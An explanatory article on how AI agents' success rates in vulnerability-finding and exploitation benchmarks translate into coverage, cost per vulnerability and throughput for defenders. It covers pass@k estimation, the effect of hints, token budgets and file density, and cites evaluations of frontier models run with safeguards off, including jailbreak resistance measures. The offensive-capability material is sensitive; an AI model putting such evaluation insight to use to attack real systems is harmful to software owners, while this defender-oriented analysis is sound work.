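# From AI success rates to coverage and cost per vulnerability: how defenders and attackers read the same score

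## What a success rate measures

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids. Many vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program copies input into a space too small for it and the surplus overwrites neighbouring data. A well-chosen input can then change what the program does next. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim, such as reading a secret file or running the attacker's own code. To find vulnerabilities before attackers do, software owners have long relied on human reviewers and on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input until it crashes. In the last few years, they have also started using AI to find them.

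The AI systems that do this work are agents. A language model on its own returns one response to one prompt, whereas an agent works in a loop. Nie, Guo and colleagues describe this loop in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of 100 papers. The agent observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and collects the results. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from prompt to final answer. Testers usually cap a run by time, by the number of turns in the loop, or by tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

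Most tests of hacking ability use prepared targets. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a format that comes from human hacking contests, the organiser hides a secret string (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves the flag. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent must chain many steps together in a simulated network. Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of puzzles. CyberGym, for example, contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. For each, the agent reads a description and must produce an input that crashes the program.

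Finding a vulnerability and exploiting one are separate skills. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of the public evidence on one Anthropic model, and found that they mostly measure how well AI constructs exploits. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which AI still had room to score higher.

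### What a defender wants to know

The results of these tests are nearly always published as success rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a large set of CTFs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

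The 73% is of little use to someone who maintains a large codebase. They want to know what share of the vulnerabilities in their code a search has found. This is vulnerability coverage, or recall in statistics. It differs from search coverage, the share of the code that the search has examined, because an agent can read every file and still miss most of the vulnerabilities.

Defenders also have a budget, so they need to know the cost per true vulnerability, which is the total spent on a search, including failed runs and checking, divided by the number of distinct real vulnerabilities it found. Ten runs that all find the same flaw count as ten successes in a benchmark table but only one vulnerability in this calculation.

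Defenders also have limited staff. Throughput is the number of vulnerabilities that pass through a stage in a given time. The stages are finding a vulnerability, confirming it, reporting it to the code's maintainers, and fixing it. The slowest stage limits the throughput of the whole process.

A success rate is one input to all three quantities, but it doesn't determine any of them by itself. The other inputs include how many vulnerabilities the code contains, how much of the code contains none, how many of the agent's reports are false, and how quickly people can make repairs. The rate itself is also ambiguous, because laboratories publish several different measures under that name.

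### One run or several: pass@1 and pass@k

The success rate per run, p, is the chance that one run succeeds on a target that contains a vulnerability. The average of p over the tasks in a benchmark is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k runs on the same task succeeds is pass@k, which never falls as k grows.

An agent's success rate can rise considerably when it is allowed more attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. According to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model of that name solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

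The usual way of estimating pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions, and tested it on 164 hand-written problems with automatic tests for each. Researchers before them had produced exactly k answers per problem and looked at whether any passed, which gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead produced a larger number n of answers (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

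pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n recorded runs. The numerator is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. Their ratio is therefore the share of possible k-run selections without a single success, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one. The calculation is done for each task, and the average over tasks is the benchmark score.

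Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times and succeeds 4 times. Its pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. For pass@12, there are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 runs. Exactly 12 runs failed, so only one of these selections contains only failures, and the pass@12 estimate is 1 − 1/1,820, or 99.9%.

The estimator draws 12 runs without replacement from the 16 already made, so every failure drawn leaves fewer failures in the pool. After 11 failures, five runs remain and four of them are successes, so the chance that the twelfth draw is also a failure is 1 in 5. A simpler calculation treats the 12 runs as new ones, each with a 25% chance of success. It keeps the chance of failure at 3 in 4 for every run, so all 12 fail with probability 0.75^12, or 3.2%, and at least one succeeds 96.8% of the time.

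The 4 successes in 16 runs are only a sample. If the agent's true rate were known to be 25%, 96.8% would be correct and 99.9% would be too high. But an agent with that true rate will sometimes succeed only once in 16 runs, or not at all. After one success, the shortcut gives 54% and the estimator gives 75%. Averaged over all possible results of 16 runs at a true rate of 25%, the shortcut gives about 91.2% and the estimator exactly 96.8%. The estimator is unbiased in this sense, which is why Chen and colleagues advised against the shortcut.

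An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 12 runs drawn from 16, a single task can only score 0, 75, 95, 99.3, 99.9 or 100%, so one lucky run raises the score from 0 to 75%. More runs per task make the estimate much more precise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 successes in 200 runs, again a rate of 25%, where both formulas give a pass@10 between 94 and 95%.

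The calculation also has to be done task by task, because tasks differ in difficulty. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance per attempt on every SRE-Bench task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. The reported figure is 68.7%, so there must be many tasks that Sol almost never solves, and extra attempts at those rarely help.

A user who needs every run to work cares about the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. At 25% per run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is about 1 in 17 million, and even at 90% it is only 28%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing measure of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The model passes at a budget of n attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The attacker needs only one of the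 n attacks to work, and pass@n measures the chance of that.

### Different measurements under one name

Each laboratory or institute chooses its own k, budget, starting information and scoring rule. The entries below come from AISI, from Epoch AI's notes on the benchmarks it collected, and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Runs or budget | Published score | Source |
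|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert CTFs | A system that holds a flag | 5 runs, up to 50 million tokens | Average success rate | AISI |
| OpenAI professional CTFs | A system that holds a flag | 16 runs | pass@12 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI cyber ranges | An emulated network and a broad aim | 16 attempts count | pass@16 | Epoch AI |
| SCONE-Bench (Anthropic) | Code of a financial contract that attackers once exploited | 8 attempts count | pass@8 | Epoch AI |
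| CVE-Bench, OpenAI's version | A web application, without source code or description of the flaw | 34 of the 40 tasks | pass@1 | Epoch AI |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable build of a browser component, and the patch for the flaw | 5 runs per flaw in each of two modes, 300 turns | Steps reached out of 16, or full exploits | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier model found | 5 runs on each of 50 crash types | Full exploits | Anthropic |
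| OSS-Fuzz (Anthropic) | An entry point into a program, no hint about the flaw | About 830 entry points | Grade from 0 to 1 | Anthropic |

Two scores can be incomparable just because they use different values of k. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on the professional CTFs, at pass@12. If all the tasks were equally hard, a success rate of only 24% per run would produce that score. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the rate per run would be 96.3%. The published score is consistent with any rate in between. Epoch AI also quotes OpenAI's description of its method as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). Taken literally, this would count a task as solved if even one of 16 runs succeeded, which is pass@16. OpenAI may well mean the standard estimator, but its wording is ambiguous.

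The number of runs behind an estimate varies too. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on code-writing benchmarks, reports that the developers of the model StarCoder used 200 runs per problem for open-source models and 20 for models behind a commercial interface. The estimator cannot calculate pass@100 from 20 runs. The best model settings can also depend on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Temperature controls how varied the model's output is, and variety helps when only the best of many attempts counts.

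A success rate on a long task reflects both the model and its token budget, and the budget has a large effect. The Aggregate Digest reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cooling Tower, a seven-step AISI range that simulates an attack on an industrial control network. The model completed an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million. On another range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens and expected further gains with a larger budget.

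Hints probably have an even larger effect, as two results for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier model had found, named the type of crash to start from, and left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that confines a compromised page. The model built full exploits in 245 of 250 runs, or 98%. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it received only an entry point and had to find a flaw itself. It caused at least a memory-safety crash, enough to score above zero, in 78.7% of runs, but reached the top grade, control over what the program executes next, on only 17 of roughly 830 targets, or 2%. The two tests used different software, so the hints cannot account for the whole gap. But quoting either 98% or 2% as the model's success rate at exploitation leaves out most of the information.

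Success rates also depend on the scoring rules. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps from a first crash to full control, or 74%, but it achieved a full exploit in only 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Half of the 410 runs used a mode in which the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the average in that mode was higher, at 12.61 steps. ExploitGym asks agents to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Anthropic counts 869 tasks in it, while Epoch AI counts 898. Epoch AI also rescales the scores to a maximum of 65%, because the benchmark's designers told it that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code. Dividing by that maximum would turn the 42.4% that noze lists for GPT-6 Astra into 65%.

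Success rates also depend on safeguards. Developers usually measure cyber capability with safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did for all these results. The public version of the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, passes flagged requests to an older model, so its performance on cyber tasks is close to the older model's. An approved security team and an ordinary customer therefore get different success rates from the same model weights.

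Nie and colleagues call the assessment protocols in this field "often incomparable". A score is usable when it is reported with its k, budget, starting information and definition of success. Comparisons between models in one table, made by one tester under the same conditions, are much more reliable than comparisons across tables.

### Something has to pick out the successful run

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which of the k runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. Codex-S, a version of their model with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% when the tests were used to select among 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, it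 solved 44.5%. About 33 of the roughly 40 percentage points gained from repeated sampling therefore depended on the tests.

In a CTF, the flag is the oracle. The agent either has the secret string or does not, and failed runs do no harm beyond their cost. Success is harder to verify in vulnerability benchmarks. CyberGym counts a crash only if the patched version of the program does not crash on the same input, because otherwise the agent may have hit a different flaw. This rule matters because frontier models cause some kind of crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Epoch AI. In ExploitGym, an AI judge decides whether a successful exploit used the intended vulnerability, and in Anthropic's tests the judge was the same model that was being tested. The benchmark's judging method was validated against cases audited by experts, but it is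 still a weaker oracle than a secret string.

Ordinary code contains no flag to confirm that a report is correct. If 12 runs on the same file produce 12 different reports and only one is true, that counts as a pass@12 success, but the defender still has to work out which report is true. Some kinds of flaw can be checked automatically, for example with a memory-error detector that confirms a crash, and for those kinds pass@k carries over fairly well to real searches. For others, such as a missing permission check that lets one customer read another's invoices, someone has to understand what the program is supposed to do.

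### Which tests are near their ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum can be below 100%, since some tasks have faulty descriptions or no solution. By late 2026, many well-known cybersecurity benchmarks were saturated.

Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its September 2026 system card because the benchmark was saturated. The score on its Firefox test is 98%. According to the Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.5 had reached 93.1% at pass@1 on CVE-Bench by June. Claude Mythos Preview exploited every contract it faced in SCONE-Bench, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security-testing company Irregular, found that Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research and exploitation.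 It scored 52% on evading detection, and none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.

AI models also solved AISI's newest range quickly. The range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that went through a security design review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted route to compromise, which makes it more realistic than a puzzle whose author knows the answer. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs with safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success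 rate on this network, but the true rate could be below 100%. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still solve all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

Some tests leave room for higher scores. OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, according to the security site CyberMaterial. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, reached 48.5% in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If Epoch AI's ceiling of 65% is about right and applies to OpenAI's setup, the newest model already solves around three quarters of what is solvable.

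GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench set but 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, noze reports. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the training data may have included the original ones or write-ups of them. The two scores don't show which explanation is right, but either should concern a defender, because nobody has written up the vulnerabilities that are still undiscovered.

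### A codebase with invented numbers

An example shows how a success rate translates into coverage, cost and throughput. Suppose a codebase of 1,000 files contains 20 vulnerabilities, each in a different file. The density, the share of searched units that contain a vulnerability, is 2%. Each run examines one file and costs $10. If the file contains a vulnerability, the run finds it with probability p = 0.3.

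All of these numbers are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic easy. They also simplify the problem, because the owner of a real codebase would not know that there are 20 vulnerabilities, and real vulnerabilities are not all equally hard to find. The 0.3 applies only to the 20 files that contain a vulnerability. A run on any of the other 980 files also costs $10, and the best it can do is report nothing.

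## From a prepared target to an unsearched codebase

A benchmark built from this codebase would contain 20 tasks, one for each vulnerable file. It would leave out the other 980 files, because a task with nothing to find can't produce a success. An agent working through the benchmark would therefore start each task with the information that the file contains a vulnerability. An agent searching the whole codebase doesn't have that information, and it spends most of its runs on files without a vulnerability.

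### What comes with a benchmark task

Most benchmark tasks supply further help. *CyberGym* (2025) defines four levels of help for the benchmark of the same name. At level 0, the agent gets only the unpatched code and may look for any vulnerability. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a written description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when a known input crashed the program. Level 3 adds the patch, which shows the exact lines the maintainers changed.

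The target also has to run. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *BountyBench* from 40 vulnerabilities for which software projects had paid rewards. They set up each of the 25 affected systems by hand, including servers and databases, and report that adding a system or task can take tens of hours. A defender usually has a working build of their own software already, but someone who searches other people's projects has to make one.

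The most valuable help a benchmark gives is probably the vulnerability's location. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) compares what earlier benchmarks disclose about it. Several give the model a single function or code change to judge, and CyberGym's descriptions give the approximate location. The paper's own benchmark withholds the location. The agent gets a whole repository and a class of weakness, such as uncontrolled use of memory, and must return the files that the later security fix changed.

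The best of 27 models, GPT-5.5, found on average 22% of the files it should have named, and 31% of the files it named were correct. In 38.4% of the 500 tasks, no model located anything correctly. Each agent could use only 15 read-only commands per task, so a longer search would probably do better, as would newer models. But GPT-5.5's scores are low for a model that had nearly saturated CVE-Bench.

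### The density correction

On a prepared target, each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, so one success takes 1/p runs and costs c/p on average. For the codebase in the worked example, where c is $10 and p is 0.3, that is about $33.

In a search, the agent examines a file without knowing whether it contains a vulnerability. A run succeeds only if the file contains one, which has probability d (the density), and the agent then finds it, which has probability p. The chance of success per run is d × p, and the average cost of a success is

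c / (d × p)

With d = 0.02 and p = 0.3, each run has a 0.6% chance of finding a vulnerability, and the cost per vulnerability is $1,667. One run on every file costs $10,000 and finds 0.3 × 20 = 6 vulnerabilities on average, which is also $1,667 each.

The search costs 50 times as much per success as the benchmark, and this factor is just 1/d. It doesn't depend on the model or on the price of a run. A better model lowers both costs in the same proportion:

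| Success rate per run (p) | Prepared target | Search, density 2% | Search, density 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $33 | $1,667 | $16,667 |
| 0.6 | $17 | $833 | $8,333 |
| 1.0 | $10 | $500 | $5,000 |

Even a model with a perfect benchmark score would cost $500 per vulnerability at a density of 2%, because it would have to read 50 files to find each vulnerable one. Density therefore often matters more to a defender than the remaining differences in p between the best models.

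The formula assumes that a run costs the same on every file. A real agent may give up quickly on a harmless file, or it may use its whole budget looking for something that isn't there. If a run on an empty file costs c₀ instead of c, the cost per success becomes

(d × c + (1 − d) × c₀) / (d × p)

At c₀ = $4 this comes to $687, and at c₀ = $15 it comes to $2,483. Nearly all the money is spent on empty files, so making them cheaper to dismiss saves almost as much as an equal cut in the price of every run. The formula also assumes that the code is searched only once and that checking reports is free and always accurate.

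Estimating p is a bigger problem. It should be the success rate on a vulnerable file when the AI has no description of the vulnerability and no assurance that the file contains one. Most published rates come from tasks that include such help, so using one of them underestimates the cost of the search. Correcting for density takes only arithmetic, but the drop in success without hints has to be measured in experiments.

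### The same targets with and without help

Irregular and the research team of the cloud-security company Wiz built ten websites, each with a flag and a vulnerability that resembled a real case. Their report, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, gives results for three 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working on one site at a time, the models solved nine of the ten challenges, at a cost of at most $10 per success, including failed runs. The testers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer solved all nine. They jumped between subdomains and tested surface-level issues instead of following up promising leads.

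A factor of 2 to 2.5 is small next to 50, probably because vulnerabilities were very dense on this domain. It hosted the challenges, so a large share of the places an agent could look contained one. The flags also remained, so finding one confirmed that an agent had succeeded. An ordinary company's domain has neither advantage, and the factor there is probably much larger.

BountyBench shows a wider gap. In its Detect task, the agent gets a running system and its code, and has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. The Exploit task adds details of one specific vulnerability and a program that checks whether the exploit works. With up to three attempts, the agents scored as follows:

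| Agent | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |

Detect attempts also used more tokens. For these four agents, the token cost per success was 14 to 53 times as high in Detect as in Exploit. These ratios are very rough, since each agent had only two to five Detect successes. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because an exploit for a vulnerability outside the benchmark's list counts only if it visibly damages the system.

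These models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the effect of partial hints will probably last longer. Without hints, the eight agents that Zhang and colleagues tested completed Detect tasks worth $9,700 in rewards. When the prompt named the class of weakness, the total rose to $18,705. The hint did not give a location, but it ruled out most of what an agent might otherwise have looked for.

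A newer test, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), separates finding a vulnerable page from exploiting it. It covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. When GPT-5.5 received only the address of each application, it exploited an average of 16.1% of the vulnerabilities per attempt. When the prompt also listed the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each, it exploited 33.0%. Agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the start page, but only 11% of those six away. Search was not the only difficulty, because GPT-5.5 still failed on two thirds of the vulnerabilities when the prompt listed the pages and flaw types.

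The amount of code in the prompt matters too. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's model o3 on a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Each run was a single prompt, without an agent loop or tools. It asked for use-after-free bugs, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan ran the test 100 times with each of two amounts of code:

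| Code supplied | Found the known vulnerability | Reported no bug | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,300 lines, one command handler | 8 | 66 | 28 |
| About 12,000 lines, all command handlers | 1 | No breakdown | No breakdown; signal to noise about 1:50 |

The published figures for the smaller amount of code add up to 102, so one of them must be slightly off. In the runs with more code, o3 also reported a similar vulnerability that Heelan had not known about. It was real and became the CVE in the title.

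The code grew by a factor of 3.6, but the success rate fell by a factor of 8. A searcher who doesn't know which handler is vulnerable has to cover all 12,000 lines. Reading them in one prompt takes about 100,000 tokens and has a 1% chance of finding this flaw. Reading them in four pieces of about 27,000 tokens each takes roughly as many tokens and has about an 8% chance, if the rate for the smaller prompt holds. Each piece would need to include the shared code that handles connections, and this overlap would reduce the advantage somewhat. The factor of 8 is also uncertain, since one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

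Both prompts relied on knowledge that a fresh search would lack. Heelan set the depth of the smaller extract so that it included everything needed to understand the flaw, and he named the right class of bug. Even the larger extract covered less than half of the module, which has 26,400 lines in 58 files by noperator's count.

### Did isolating the code do the hard part?

The same question caused a dispute in April 2026, after Anthropic showcased several vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found, including two in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the vulnerable functions and gave them to small, cheap models.

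All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, in which network data overflows a fixed-size buffer. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on how very large numbers wrap around. Only one model recovered the full chain of reasoning and one other recovered part of it, even though the prompt included a hint to consider wraparound. Fort concluded that cheap models can do much of the analysis once a good system has narrowed the search.

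Critics objected that narrowing the search was the hard part. In the formula, a test on the right function measures p and sets d to 1. Fort accepts much of this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The models' behaviour on repaired code also supports the objection, because a model that reports a flaw in nearly everything will report one in the right function too. When Fort gave six of them the patched FreeBSD function three times each, only one recognised it as safe every time.

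*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection. Five models were given the same two flaws, eight times each with the whole file and eight times each with only the vulnerable function. With the whole file, only 3 of 80 runs named the vulnerable function as the main finding, and another 18 mentioned it as a secondary one. With the function alone, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 16 of their runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. Even one file is a tiny part of an operating system, so this drop in p is in addition to the density correction.

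Other testers got better results on files. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. The prompts and the scaffold probably explain the difference. Vidoc says scanning a file costs under $30. At $30 per file, scanning each of the FreeBSD kernel's approximately 35,000 files once would cost roughly $1 million.

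AISLE responded by making each run much cheaper. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that skips ranking the files and feeds every one to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. It scanned the FreeBSD kernel in 10 hours. Hundreds of reports survived an automatic filter, and Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40. A number of these were real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed by the time of writing. Model fees for all the experiments totaled under $100, excluding review time. On the file with Anthropic's showcase flaw, the model succeeded in two of three trials. Fort gives no such result for the OpenBSD flaw.

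A low density of vulnerable files is affordable if c is low enough and p isn't close to zero, which is a good reply to the claim that cheap models only work on isolated code. But a cheap scan of many files without vulnerabilities also produces many false reports. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same scanner with two local models on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. With one model, Gemma 4 31B, 30 reports survived the filter, but only one described a real defect, and it wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. The model found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the vulnerable file, so the miss was bad luck, but the false reports were a lasting problem.

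A test on phpIPAM, a web application, also suggests that reaching the right file can be harder than recognising the flaw in it. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security review, describes how Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on an unpublished vulnerability. An autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A local model that went through the code file by file found it every time, using 120 million tokens. Nearly every model Zhang tried recognised the flaw once the review reached the relevant file.

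### Crashes per place searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that more closely resembles a real search. Anthropic ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, across about 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes next. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a handful in the third and fourth, and ten in the fifth.

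This works out to a yield of about 8.5% per entry point for the low tiers and 0.14%, or one in 700, for the top tier. The yield is d × p, the share of entry points that lead to such a flaw times the chance that the model finds it. A defender can calculate a cost from the yield alone, since one crash takes about 12 runs at 8.5%, but can't calculate vulnerability coverage from it. A yield of 8.5% could mean that 8.5% of entry points lead to such a flaw and the model finds every one, or that half do and the model finds 17% of them, leaving most of the flaws in place.

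Yields allow a fair comparison between models on the same targets, because the density of flaws is the same for both. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases and the next in about 100. If these counts don't overlap, Mythos Preview's success rate on such flaws was a little over twice as high. Mythos 5.1 later caused crashes in a much larger share of runs, but on different entry points, so the increase could reflect a higher density of flaws as well as a better model.

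A crash shows that some input makes a program fail, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker can deliver that input to the program in normal use and gain something by it. PentesterLab describes a crash that GPT-5.5-Cyber caused in the compression library zlib. The model then found that the crash required an unrealistic state, which the calling program would have to create, and judged this unlikely in practice.

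Crashes that an attacker can cause vary in value. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine, but anyone who can reach the machine over the network can trigger it repeatedly and take down a company's services. Carlini and colleagues also found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory. They rate it below critical severity and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The 595 crashes may also come from fewer than 595 flaws, because several entry points of one project can lead to the same flaw.

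### Searching the likeliest files first

Vulnerabilities tend to cluster in certain kinds of code, so a searcher can raise the density of vulnerabilities in the code they examine by starting there. To find unknown vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. They then started agents on the highest-rated files and worked down the list, giving each agent a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw.

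Suppose a rating of this kind puts 100 of the 1,000 files in the worked codebase at the top, and these contain 10 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The figures for one run per file are then:

| Files | Density | Cost | Vulnerabilities found | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 10% | $1,000 | 3 | $333 |
| Other 900 | 1.1% | $9,000 | 3 | $3,000 |
| All 1,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 6 | $1,667 |

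Ranking the files brings the cheap discoveries forward but doesn't change the cost of a full pass, so it saves money only if the search stops early. It also makes early results overstate the total. A defender who extrapolated from the first 100 files would expect 30 vulnerabilities from the full pass but find only 6.

If the search stops after the top 100 files, it has found 3 of the 20 vulnerabilities. Ten of the other 17 are in files that no agent has opened, and more runs on the top 100 cannot find them. The defender also can't tell whether the ranking was any good, because that depends on what the low-rated files contain. A spot check of 100 randomly chosen low-rated files, with one run on each, would cost another $1,000 and have about a 70% chance of finding nothing.

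A narrow search can also miss simple flaws. While investigating a real incident, Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan had found on a server. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all on the assumption that those directories hid a sophisticated flaw, and found nothing. A human investigator tried a much longer list of possible paths and within about five minutes found an administration page that still accepted its default password.

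## How vulnerability coverage grows with repeated runs

In the example codebase, running the agent once on each file finds 6 of the 20 vulnerabilities on average. Agents don't do the same thing every time, so a second run will usually find something new. How many new vulnerabilities it finds depends on why the first run missed the rest.

### Reading the code is not enough

The first search examined every file, so its search coverage is 100%, but its vulnerability coverage is 30%. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in real code in *HoF-Bench*. They took 95 vulnerabilities that their company AISLE's AI system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. For each vulnerability, they put one to seven files into the prompt, including the vulnerable one, without saying what the flaw was. Ten small, cheap models searched each set of files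 four times.

The best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in its four attempts. In the version of the test where a model first wrote a briefing on the code, all ten models missed the same 11 vulnerabilities in all 40 attempts, nine of them in C code. An AI system had already found every vulnerability in this benchmark, so the models probably found a smaller share of all the vulnerabilities in those files.

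An agent can even find the relevant line of code and not act on it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on n8n, a workflow automation tool. The model Kimi K2.6 read the function that stops a running job and identified that it accepts a job's ID without checking whether the job belongs to the caller. The vulnerability was that one user could stop another user's job, but the model never tried to do this.

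A finer measure of search coverage helps somewhat. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a scanner that divides each repository into cells, each pairing an area of the code with a type of attack. Checking a file for injection flaws fills one cell but leaves the cell for timing leaks in that file empty. A filled cell means only that an agent looked for that type of flaw in that area. Cloudflare gives no figure for the share of vulnerabilities its scanner misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real codebase.

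### Expected coverage after k passes

Call one run on every file a pass. Each vulnerability i has its own success rate p_i, the chance that one run on its file finds it. A single run misses it with probability 1 − p_i. If the runs are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging over the N vulnerabilities in the codebase gives

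expected coverage after k passes = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

This is pass@k with the vulnerabilities in a codebase in place of the tasks in a benchmark. For k = 1, it reduces to the average of the p_i, which is pass@1. Files without a vulnerability don't appear in the formula, but they account for most of the cost.

If every p_i is 0.3, the second pass finds 30% of the remaining 14 vulnerabilities, or 4.2, and the third finds 2.9. The total is 16.6 after five passes and 19.4 after ten.

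The formula requires only the runs to be independent of one another, not the vulnerabilities. Some scaffolds deliberately make runs dependent by giving later agents the earlier agents' findings so that they look elsewhere. This should make coverage grow faster than the formula predicts.

### Three codebases with the same pass@1

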